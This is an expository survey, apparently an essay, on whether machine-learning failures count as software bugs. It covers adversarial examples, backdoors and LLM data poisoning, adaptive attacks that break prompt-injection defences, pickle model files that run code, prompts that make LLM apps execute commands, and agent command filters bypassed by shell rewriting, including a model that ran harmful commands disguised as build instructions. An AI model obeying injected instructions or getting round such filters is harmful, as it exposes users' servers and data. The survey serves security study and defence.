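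The method also works on real networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each colour value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and a well-known network labelled it a gibbon. A larger, visible change of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised one network's error rate on handwritten digits from about 1% to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

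*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concludes that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, a property that designers choose because it makes training easier. If so, adversarial examples come from a design trade-off, and looking for a coding error would be pointless. The explanation has not held up well. Networks built from the usual components divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear only inside each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different regions, and that the attack's direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. The fast gradient sign method, which the 2014 paper based on its linear explanation, evidently does not need the network to be linear between the two images, so its success is weak evidence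 for that explanation.

### Features or bugs?

Another explanation led to a direct experimental dispute in 2019, where "bug" meant an aberration in the classifier unrelated to real patterns in the data, which is narrower than the usual sense.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people cannot see. The paper defines a feature as a function *f* that turns an input into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Fragile features are useful but not robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish them from robust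 ones, since both lower the loss.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They assigned each class a wrong target class by a fixed rule, for example turning every dog into a cat.
3. They changed each training image imperceptibly so that the classifier gave the target class, and relabelled the image accordingly. To a person, every label in the new collection was wrong.
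4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this collection and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

Under the fixed rule, the new classifier got 43.7% of the normal photographs right, compared with 63.3% when the experimenters chose the target classes at random. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The fixed rule is the harder test because everything visible in the "cat" images showed a dog, so a classifier that relied on what people see would have done worse than guessing. Only the adversarial changes connected the images to the correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that these changes carry real information about the classes, in a form people cannot perceive.

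On this account, the classifier works as its developers specified, because they trained it for accuracy and fragile features make it more accurate. Any defect is in the specification, which did not rule out using patterns that people cannot see.

In a reply, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced adversarial examples that lack this property. Nakkiran trained ten further networks on the same photographs and searched for changes that would mislead the target network while the other ten still answered correctly. Any pattern that networks in general learn from the data should then drop out, leaving only quirks of the target. Nakkiran's repeat of the relabelling experiment, in which each class took the label of the next, gave these results:

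| | Ordinary adversarial images | Nakkiran's images |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Mislead a freshly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal tests after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy if every test label is also moved to the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The special images fooled their target nearly as reliably as ordinary adversarial images, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the true classes. It learned to give the wrong labels to what the pictures visibly showed. Training on ordinary adversarial images also had a smaller effect here than in the original experiment, 23.7% against 43.7%, so the size of the effect depends on how the experimenter makes the images.

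Nakkiran also built a case in which the data contain no fragile features. The task is to tell black squares from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and one label in ten wrong. A simple classifier solves it perfectly even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A large network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed after a change of 0.01, but the same network was robust after a single pass through the data. This failure is much closer to an ordinary bug, because a developer can find the cause and remove it by stopping training earlier.

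Ilyas and colleagues accepted the results. They replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features, and that the problem "will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models". Both sides can be right, and they largely agree on the facts. A developer who removed every quirk of the kind Nakkiran found would still have a vulnerable classifier. The dispute settles less about exploits than the papers' titles suggest, because an attacker who wants a wrong label can use either kind of example without knowing which it is.

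### Too many features for the available neurons

Recent work looks inside the network for the cause of adversarial vulnerability. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised the idea of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activities and letting the directions overlap. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so the overlaps rarely matter. The paper reports that superposition made its small models vulnerable to adversarial examples, but makes no firm claim about how much this matters in practice.

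The mechanism resembles the sum in the linear classifier. The network's reading of a feature is that feature's own strength plus the strength of each other active feature multiplied by its overlap with the first. If the feature for "speed limit" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 50 unrelated features, an attacker who activates each of those at a strength of 0.2 adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.5 to the reading, although nothing in the picture looks like a speed limit sign. Natural images almost never activate that combination.

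In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between adversarial vulnerability and superposition, in which a model packs more features together than it has neurons. They varied each and measured the other in a model that had to pass 100 features through 20 neurons. When they made features rarer, the model packed more of them together and became more vulnerable, apart from one dip. When they trained the model to resist attacks, it packed fewer. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could only test the effect of training against attacks, and only with an indirect measure of superposition. They also found that a PGD attack raised the number of active features near the network's output from 126 to 351, which is consistent with attacks working by activating many unrelated features. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition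 directly in a real model, so they cannot say how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps and compared it with the attacks that PGD found. In their artificial task, the two pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical. When they gave the model enough neurons to keep all its classes apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They then attacked image classifiers whose last stage they had narrowed. With two neurons for ten classes, the overlaps predicted the side effects of an attack well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Superposition in the last stage is therefore enough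 to cause adversarial examples but, as the researchers stress, it cannot be their only cause.

If superposition is an important cause, "bug" fits badly. The overlaps are a form of compression that lets a network represent more than its size would otherwise allow. Gorton and Lewis point out that removing them would mean giving up that capacity. Fixing an ordinary bug, such as the sensor's missing length check, involves no such loss.

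### Attacks that carry over to other models

Szegedy and colleagues noticed early that an adversarial example made for one network often misleads another, an effect usually called transfer. They altered handwritten digits to fool one small network, and a second network with a different architecture misclassified 20.3% of them. The second network made no errors on digits altered with stronger random noise. Transfer also occurred between networks that had no training examples in common.

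Adversarial examples carry over between networks that share no weights and no code for the task, sometimes even to a different type of learning algorithm. Memory corruption exploits have no close counterpart to this. The 32-byte message that takes over the sensor contains one particular address and assumes a 16-byte buffer. Another company's sensor may have the same type of mistake, but its buffer will be a different size and in a different place, so the same message will most likely crash it or do nothing. An exploit works unchanged on another product mainly when both contain the same code.

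The theory of fragile features explains why an attack made against one network can also fool another, since two networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network designs on their relabelled images. The designs that learned most from those images were also misled most often by transferred attacks. Nakkiran's examples fit the theory as well, because new networks neither learned anything from them nor were fooled by them.

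Stevinson and colleagues controlled how often attacks transferred between models by changing the statistics of the training data in an artificial task. These statistics determined how freely a model could arrange its overlapping features. When the data left the arrangement open, models trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when the data partly fixed the arrangement and 98% when the data fixed it almost completely.

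Because of transfer, an attacker who cannot see inside a company's model can train a substitute, craft the attack on that, and send the result to the company. Transfer also makes the flaw harder to locate. If independently built products fail on the same altered picture, the natural place to look is the data or task they share, and no single maker can be said to have made the mistake.

### Adversarial training as a patch

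Adversarial training is the nearest thing to a patch. The developer attacks the model during training and adds the resulting inputs, with correct labels, to the training examples. Ordinary training chooses the weights that minimize the average of *L*(*x*, *y*), whereas adversarial training minimizes the average of the largest *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*) that any permitted *d* can produce. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut their network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

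The best results have improved since then, but they remain far from a fix. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary ones, using a public leaderboard whose entries go up to 2024. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of normal photographs correctly, but this drops to 75.28% if an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. For ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes, the 30 hardened models average 73.12% on normal images and 46.69% under attack, even though the permitted change is half as large.

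Bunzel is mainly interested in how much normal accuracy models lose when they are hardened. Papers on hardened models seldom report how well the same design performs without hardening. On ImageNet, where a direct comparison was possible for every model, hardening lowers normal accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average. The drop on CIFAR-10 is similar at 7.6 points, but more than half of those comparisons use a related design as a stand-in.

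A software patch that adds the comparison with 16 to the sensor's code, by contrast, stops every overlong name, whoever sends it, and still accepts all valid names. A patch that let through a quarter of the overlong names and rejected one valid name in twelve would not count as a fix. Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training. Rotating the image, shifting its colours or putting a sticker on the sign is outside the bound.

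More training data and larger networks help make image classifiers more robust to adversarial inputs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which robustness rose with both, and the trend suggested it would level off near 90%. Part of the remaining gap exists because some of the altered images mislead people too. The same paper cites evidence that larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

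### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have proposed many other defences, and a large share of them failed soon after publication. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists several of these failures. An attack defeated defensive distillation, then the leading defence for images, within a year. In 2018 researchers broke a group of defences shortly after a major conference had accepted them. These defences relied on gradient masking, which made the gradient useless to an attacker but didn't remove the errors it would have led to. Attackers who estimated the gradient by other means still found those errors. Shuffling a program's memory layout has the same weakness, because it leaves the overflow bug in place.

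The lesson was that a defence has to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Researchers working on language models largely forgot this, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Most developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection had tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

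The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Two of the defences are meant to keep an agent focused on its user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. The success rate against them was as low as 1% with a fixed list of attacks, but above 95% for both with the adaptive search. Two attack methods succeeded 96% and 98% of the time against a defence that adds a specially optimised instruction to block jailbreaks. Human attackers did better than the programs and succeeded in every scenario they attempted. With image classifiers, by contrast, a simple program finds attacks far more reliably than any person. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient methods unreliable for language models.

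Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks use automatic optimisation, while developers of defences still test mostly against handwritten templates. They also tested eight defences and found none that was secure, useful and fast at the same time. Some defences score well because they make the agent ignore most of what it reads. This doesn't lower their scores on the usual benchmarks, because the user's request there already contains everything the agent needs. An email assistant that never acts on the content of an email is safe from injected instructions, but it also can't follow the directions in a message that its user asked it to act on.

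A defence outside the model may work better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, learning from each failure. The five defences that relied on the model or on screening its input all failed, after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attempts. A filter written in ordinary code, which blocked any response containing text from the instructions, let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts, including runs that combined it with other defences.

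This result should be discounted somewhat. Several of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, a vendor whose product the paper recommends. More importantly, the scoring program detected leaks by searching the response for the secret's exact text, which is nearly the same test that the filter applies. Both could have missed a secret leaked in altered form, so the count of zero leaks partly reflects how leaks were measured. The claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is also too strong. When Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but the scores were too low for any of the three secrets to have leaked.

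Still, a filter for exact text follows a fixed rule that no wording can change, and an engineer can state precisely what it blocks. It works here because engineers know in advance which strings must not leave the application. Nobody can list every string that would amount to a misleading summary or dangerous advice.

### From the laboratory to deployed systems

A successful laboratory attack proves that a working input exists, which is strong evidence against a defence meant to stop all such inputs. But a defence that passes a test may only have faced a weak attacker, as happened with many of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study.

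In tests like these, a 95% success rate generally means that the search eventually found a working input for 95% of the tasks, within the number of attempts the experimenters allowed. It does not mean that 95 of 100 messages from a stranger would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, even the weakest of the five defences lasted for several hundred attempts. A company that monitors its traffic might notice that many attempts from one account, but it could not notice an attacker practising on a private copy of a similar system.

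The leaderboard figures for image classifiers also assume an attacker who knows every weight and can set every pixel exactly. Someone attacking a car has to print or paint the change, and the car's camera then records it from various distances and in changing light. Wiyatno and colleagues describe successful physical attacks using altered stop signs, patterned glasses and a 3D-printed turtle. These attacks usually need larger and more visible changes than attacks that edit pixels directly.

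The experiments make defense easier than it is in practice by limiting the size of the change. This limit makes the mathematics manageable, but few real attackers have to respect it. Serban and colleagues point out that a machine cannot tell a small change from a large one, so both do the same damage, and that a spammer may rewrite an entire email. A classifier that withstands changes of 8 steps in 255 may fail at 20. Serban and colleagues also note that researchers have sometimes exaggerated the security consequences of adversarial examples by not specifying who would attack what, and why.

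How much harm follows depends on what the application does with a wrong output, which these experiments mostly leave out.

### Backdoors as planted flaws

A backdoor is more like a discrete bug than any other flaw a model can learn. Somebody introduced it at a particular time, a particular trigger activates it, and the model would work just as well without it.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, built a network with a flaw one can point to, much like a missing length check in ordinary software. Few learned systems have a flaw like this. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the top left pixel is always black, with a value of 0. They added a path to a network that multiplies this pixel's value, *p*, by a large number, *k*, and adds the result to the score for the digit zero. On normal images *p* is 0, so the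 network behaves as before. If *k* is 1,000 and the correct digit leads zero by 5 points, raising the pixel just above 0.005, little more than one step of brightness, makes the network classify the image as a zero. Deleting the path removes the vulnerability and changes nothing else.

The same idea also works, less visibly, on networks that have no unused pixel. Tanay and colleagues altered the weights of a network that reads house numbers, making it highly sensitive to patterns that hardly vary in normal photographs. Its accuracy on normal tests was 92.0% both before and after the alteration, but the typical size of the image change needed to mislead it fell from 1.5 to 0.067, less than a twentieth of its earlier value. A buyer who checked only the network's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

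Data poisoning requires less access than editing a model's weights, since the attacker only contributes training examples. Tanay and colleagues planted backdoors with imperceptible triggers by poisoning as little as 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or about 50 of its 50,000 photographs. Nakkiran observed that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also works in reverse, as a poisoning attack that leaves every label correct. By the original figures, an attacker who can imperceptibly change every training image can make the trained classifier name the wrong class 43.7% of the time, in a pattern the attacker chooses.

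Poisoning 0.1% of a large language model's training data would take an enormous number of documents, but an attack can succeed with far fewer, because the number needed does not grow in proportion to the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned text made up roughly 0.00016% of the total.

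Making a model produce gibberish achieves little for an attacker, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant a more complicated behavior, such as writing insecure code. It also leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that developers give a model before release. Getting the documents into the data may be the easier part, since much training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

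The word "bug" describes even a backdoor imperfectly, because the training software worked correctly and the model learned what the documents contained. But the cause is separate from everything else the model learned. A developer who could find the 250 documents could delete them and train again, at great expense but with little loss of ability. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues had to rewrite every image in the CIFAR-10 training set to remove the fragile features.

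## Audits that found ordinary software bugs in AI code

A model can also give wrong answers because of bugs in the software around it, even when nothing went wrong in its training. The programs that decode its inputs, load its weights and act on its outputs contain the same kinds of bugs as any other software. Auditors look for these bugs by reading source code and by giving programs inputs that their developers did not expect.

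### A missed face treated as a crash

Fuzzing is automatic testing with huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. A fuzzer records every input that crashes the program being tested, because a crash often means that the program has corrupted its memory. A face detector that misses a face does not crash, so an ordinary fuzzer would not record the mistake.

Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, solved this with a method they called steered fuzzing. Their fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, alters inputs at random and builds on the alterations that make the target run new parts of its code. To hide a face from OpenCV, a popular library for computer vision, they proceeded as follows:

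1. They chose a photograph in which OpenCV found a face.
2. They made the program exit normally if it crashed while reading the image file, so that the fuzzer would ignore those crashes.
3. After the face detection step, they added a line that crashes the program on purpose if it has found no face.
4. They started the fuzzer, which now reported any altered image in which the face had gone undetected.

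After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzer produced a valid JPEG file that Google Photos displays as a portrait but OpenCV decodes incorrectly. The face detector therefore receives a different image from the one a person sees, and it finds no face. The result resembles an adversarial example, but the bug is in OpenCV's image decoder, and a developer can fix it there without changing the detector.

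Stevens and colleagues stress that their attack does not depend on the learned model and works at the first attempt. It does work the first time against a victim, but the search beforehand took millions of attempts on their own machine. The attack is also narrower than an adversarial example, which often transfers to other models. It does not affect a product that decodes images with a different library.

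They found seven bugs in all, some of them in Malheur, a program that sorts malicious software into families by its behaviour:

| Program | Flaw | What an attacker gains | CVE identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory corruption when freeing an image | Running code | CVE-2016-1516 |
| OpenCV | Memory corruption when freeing an image | A crash | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | Incomplete decoding of some valid JPEGs | A hidden face | None |
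| libarchive, which Malheur uses | Memory corruption when opening an archive | Running code | CVE-2016-1541 |
| Malheur | Missing bounds check | Samples sorted into the wrong families | None |
| Malheur | Rounding when converting numbers | Nothing that the auditors could find | None |
| Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library | Rounding when converting numbers | Wrong predictions | None |

A missing bounds check in Malheur can cause misclassification without a crash. Malheur keeps a table of numbers that describes every sample it has to sort, and a corrupted archive can make it write past the end of a buffer and over this table. The program then sorts the altered numbers correctly, which puts samples into the wrong families. These can include samples that other people submitted, whereas an adversarial example normally changes only its own classification. Stevens and colleagues turned off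 memory address randomization for the demonstration, so a real attacker would probably also need an address leak.

All three bugs with CVE identifiers let an attacker crash a program or run code. None of the bugs that only produced wrong answers got an identifier, and developers marked many of them WONTFIX, meaning they did not intend to act on the reports. Malheur's maintainer patched the bounds check, though. That bug seems to qualify for an identifier under the CVE Program's 2026 rules, which count harm to integrity.

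Screening uploads helps only against the crashes. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, only 7 opened without an error in another image library (about 0.2%, although the paper prints 0.0022%), so a website could use that library to reject nearly all of them in advance. The images with the hidden face passed the same check because they are valid files.

### The code beneath the frameworks

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) audited the popular frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and used 97 other packages. Caffe was much smaller but relied on 137. The audit found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE identifiers. All 15 were in packages that the frameworks used, including 11 in OpenCV.

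One of the OpenCV flaws is much like the sensor's missing length check. The code that reads bitmap images sets aside 1,024 bytes for the colour table but takes the number of colours from the file, so a file that declares too many colours overflows the buffer. Xiao and colleagues used this flaw to make a sample image classifier built on Caffe open a remote command line for the sender of the image. Another flaw, in the numerical library NumPy, makes one function loop forever when it receives an empty list, so a crafted sound file could hang a program that classifies city noises.

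Xiao and colleagues also argued that an attacker who can exploit a memory bug does not need adversarial examples. Such an attacker could overwrite the classifier's output or make the program skip the model. Xiao and colleagues described these attacks as possible but did not demonstrate them.

Since the two 2017 audits, most developers have moved from Caffe and Torch to PyTorch, and researchers have had far more material to work with. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities. Image decoders remain a weak point, however, as a flaw from 2026 shows.

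In February 2026, the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, published an advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026). It describes a chain of two flaws by which a stranger could run commands on the server:

1. The attacker sends an invalid image. The image library raises an error, and vLLM returns the error message, which contains a memory address.
2. The attacker sends the address of a crafted video. When vLLM decodes it, a JPEG 2000 decoder writes past the end of a buffer, and the attacker uses this to take control of the program.

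According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22778*, the leaked address cuts the number of guesses needed to find the right place in memory from 4 billion to about 8. The decoder is not part of vLLM, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* states that the attack depends on a separate vulnerability with its own identifier. A default installation of vLLM requires no password, and according to the advisory, the attack also works when the operator has set an access key. The vulnerability affected versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1.

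This attack requires a server hosting a model that accepts video, but it would work even if the model's weights were random numbers.

### Model files that run code

A model's weights are an input to the software that loads them, and developers routinely download weights from strangers. For years the usual file format was pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple interpreter in Python's standard library, rather than plain data.

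Most of these instructions put a number or a piece of text on a stack, or gather items from the stack into a list or dictionary. Two others are much more powerful because one fetches a function by name from any Python module on the computer and the other calls it with arguments from the stack. Legitimate files need both, since the interpreter has to rebuild an object such as an array of weights by calling the function that creates it.

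A malicious file uses the same instructions for something else:

1. It fetches the function that passes commands to the operating system.
2. It puts the attacker's command on the stack as text.
3. It calls the function with that text.
4. It then loads genuine weights, so that the victim gets a working model and has no reason to be suspicious.

The command runs while the file is loading, before the model has received any input. Pickle is working as designed, and Python's manual warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources. The vulnerability is in the application that opens them anyway. Similarly, in SQL injection the database works as designed, and the vulnerability is in the web page that passes a visitor's text to it as a command.

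MITRE's catalogue lists "deserialization of untrusted data" as weakness number 502. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) discusses an instance in Transformers, a popular library for language models, and classes it as a conventional flaw because the attack doesn't require the model to compute or output anything.

Some newer formats avoid this problem by not storing instructions. A safetensors file, for example, consists of a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers themselves, so it cannot specify a function call. A program that reads the file could still lack a length check, but that would be a programmer's mistake rather than a feature of the format.

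PyTorch kept pickle and added a restricted way of reading it. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* explains that the "weights_only" option is supposed to make PyTorch accept only basic types, such as dictionaries, lists and arrays, when loading a file. A flaw in this protection, CVE-2025-32434, came to light in April 2025. The report reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* says that PyTorch's documentation described the option as safe, but that a model file could run commands even with it switched on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0.

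Another vulnerability followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted reader did not check whether an instruction for filling in a dictionary was acting on a dictionary, or whether an array's declared size matched the data in the file. A crafted file could therefore corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 added the checks.

The option greatly reduced the operations a file may use, but it still relies on a complicated interpreter to reject everything else correctly. It also changed what counts as a flaw. Pickle's documented behavior allows a file to run commands, but when the option is on, this violates PyTorch's stated policy that a file of weights cannot do so. A developer can then find the missing check and add it.

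### When the model writes the payload

In all these cases the attacker could ignore the model's behaviour, but other flaws can only be reached through it. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and had five researchers reconstruct how an attacker would use each one. Only 41, or 1.4%, needed a language model to do something during the attack. In 20 of these, an application ran code that the model had written. Others involved database queries written by the model, actions it took through tools, and web pages that displayed its output.

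Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, had earlier searched for the most dangerous type, remote code execution. Many frameworks for building applications on language models offer a function that answers questions about a table. The framework puts the user's question in a template and sends it to a model, which writes a short Python program to compute the answer. The framework then runs that program on the server. A user who asks for the result of a different program, such as one that lists the server's files, may get it.

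Liu and colleagues' tool, LLMSmith, starts from Python's functions for executing code and traces their callers back through the source until it reaches a function meant for application developers. The researchers then checked each chain of calls by hand and found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed reading and writing files. Developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE identifiers. A prompt was enough to trigger 17, while the other three needed a crafted file or an API request.

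They also tested 51 applications that seemed likely to use such frameworks. Because a model may invent plausible output for a program that nobody ran, they asked for results that a model of the time could hardly produce without running code, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. They broke into 17 applications, 16 by running code and one by SQL injection, and in 14 cases they could take lasting control of the server. Of the remaining 34 applications, 13 did not work properly and 10 could not run code. Excluding those 23, the success rate was 17 out of 28, or about 61%.

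The model's refusals hindered some of these attacks. Seven of the 16 applications ran the code after a plain request. Another seven required wording that overcame the model's instructions or safety training, and two required a trick to get around restrictions on what the code could do. Long templates also hindered attacks by accident, because a short malicious request tended to get lost in them. Developers could not rely on either refusals or long templates to stop attacks. The few applications that blocked code execution attacks by design ran the model's code in the user's browser, where it could not harm the server.

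These prompts count as exploits under any choice of intended machine. The application's makers wanted it to answer questions about a table, but the prompts let a stranger run commands on their server. The attack requires the model, but the model only does what its developers trained it to do, which is to write the code it is asked for.

The mistake is easy to locate, because it lies where the framework runs untrusted code without protection, but it can be hard to repair. A table assistant is built to run code that a model has written, so removing the line that runs the code would stop the product from working. Ma and colleagues had 20 combinations of AI models and repair agents try to fix their collection of flaws. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both.

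### Old web flaws behind a chatbot

The same structure appears in many older kinds of attack on websites. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (August 2026) examine eight of them in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*. They describe documented cases for five and construct the other three by analogy. They conclude that the language model usually does not create the vulnerability but carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's output.

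In one documented case, someone asked the chat model of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to decode a string of scrambled text and print only the result. The result was web code, and the chat page inserted it without marking it as plain text. The browser ran the code, which could read the token that keeps the user logged in. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting and have known for decades how to prevent it, by converting the special characters before displaying the text. People who type such a prompt into their own chat expose only their own token, so an attacker would first have to get the text into someone else's conversation.

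Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also built a test application, TicketOracle, whose model can make web requests from the server. An attacker can try to make the model fetch addresses that outsiders cannot reach, which is called server-side request forgery. Across five scenarios, the seven models tested varied substantially in how susceptible they were. The application had the same vulnerability each time, so the choice of model changed only how likely an attack was to succeed.

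Coding agents carry the greatest risk of this kind because they pass a model's commands to a shell, the program that lets users control an operating system. *GuardFall*, a 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, examined eleven popular open-source agents and found that a harmful command could reach the shell in ten of them. Five of the ten had a filter that Adversa AI could bypass. The other five either had no filter and relied on a person to approve each command, or confined commands to a disposable container that users can switch off.

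The defective filters compared a command's text with a list of dangerous patterns. But a shell rewrites the text before running it, for example by removing quotation marks and filling in variables. The filter can therefore treat two commands as different even though the shell runs them identically. The hidden face relied on a similar mismatch between how OpenCV and Google Photos read the same file.

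These filters have a bug in the usual sense, because their developers meant them to stop destructive commands and they did not, though Adversa AI calls the problem "not a bug, but a dangerous convention". Longer lists of patterns will not fix it. The one agent that passed, Continue, first splits a command as a shell would and asks the user whenever the result is unclear. It did not automatically approve any of 21 disguised commands. But when the testers used its command-line version with automatic approval switched on, 18 of 24 harmful commands ran or would have run.

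The finding applies only if the model issues the command and nobody is checking the commands it runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model in the live tests, refused direct requests but complied when the same command appeared to be part of a project's build instructions. The lack of checking is common when agents run unattended.

### A stranger's message in the same batch

In some attacks, the crafted input works because of how engineers chose to carry out a model's calculation, and it is harder to say whether anything is broken. One example involves mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends every token to the few experts that suit it best. To make good use of the hardware, providers also process several users' requests together in a batch. Some implementations limit how many tokens from a batch an expert will accept:

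capacity = *k* × *C* × *B* × *T* / *n*

Here *k* is the number of experts per token, *B* the number of requests, *T* the number of tokens in each, *n* the number of experts and *C* a safety margin. If *C* is 1, each expert has room for exactly an equal share. When an expert is full, the layer drops further tokens or sends them to a less suitable expert, so one user's answer can depend on what other users have sent.

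Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, turned this into an attack on Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Their batch had eight requests of 12 tokens each, and they set the capacity to 38, a margin of about 1.6. The victim's request came last and asked for the sum of 1 and 1. Before the attack, the most likely next token was "2", at 25.9%, followed by "1", at about 20%.

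The attacker controlled the other seven requests and changed their words at random, keeping changes that made "2" less likely. At first, 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's filled the second expert's 38 places. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled all 38, so the layer dropped the victim's token, and the model's most likely answer became "1".

Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is artificial. Mixtral normally has no capacity limit, so they had to add one to attack it. The attacker also needed to fill the rest of the batch, decide its order and read the model's scores. The attack failed when each expert could accept half the batch, and also when the order was random. A follow-up, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), describes an attack that uses the shared buffers to reveal a user's prompt. The attacker puts guesses at the victim's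 words into the same batch and learns from the model's output whether a guess was right.

Despite its title, the 2024 paper does not describe an overflow like the one in the sensor example, because no data lands outside its buffer. The code drops the surplus tokens as intended, and its developers knew that this would sometimes reduce accuracy. The attack still seems a clearer case of an exploit than the altered stop sign, because it violates every customer's assumption that a stranger's message cannot change the answer to their own. It even qualifies under the strictest standard, the function that the weights compute, provided that this means the function of a single request, because the victim sent *x* and did not receive *f*(*x*).

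### Rounding errors that defeat a proof

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to an image will alter a network's answer. Its proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Single-precision numbers, which many networks use, hold about seven significant digits. In this format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips and libraries add numbers in different orders, so they give slightly different results for the same network.

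Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images for which a proof was false:

1. They darkened an ordinary image until the verifier could only just prove that the network's answer was safe.
2. They had the verifier find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the answer.
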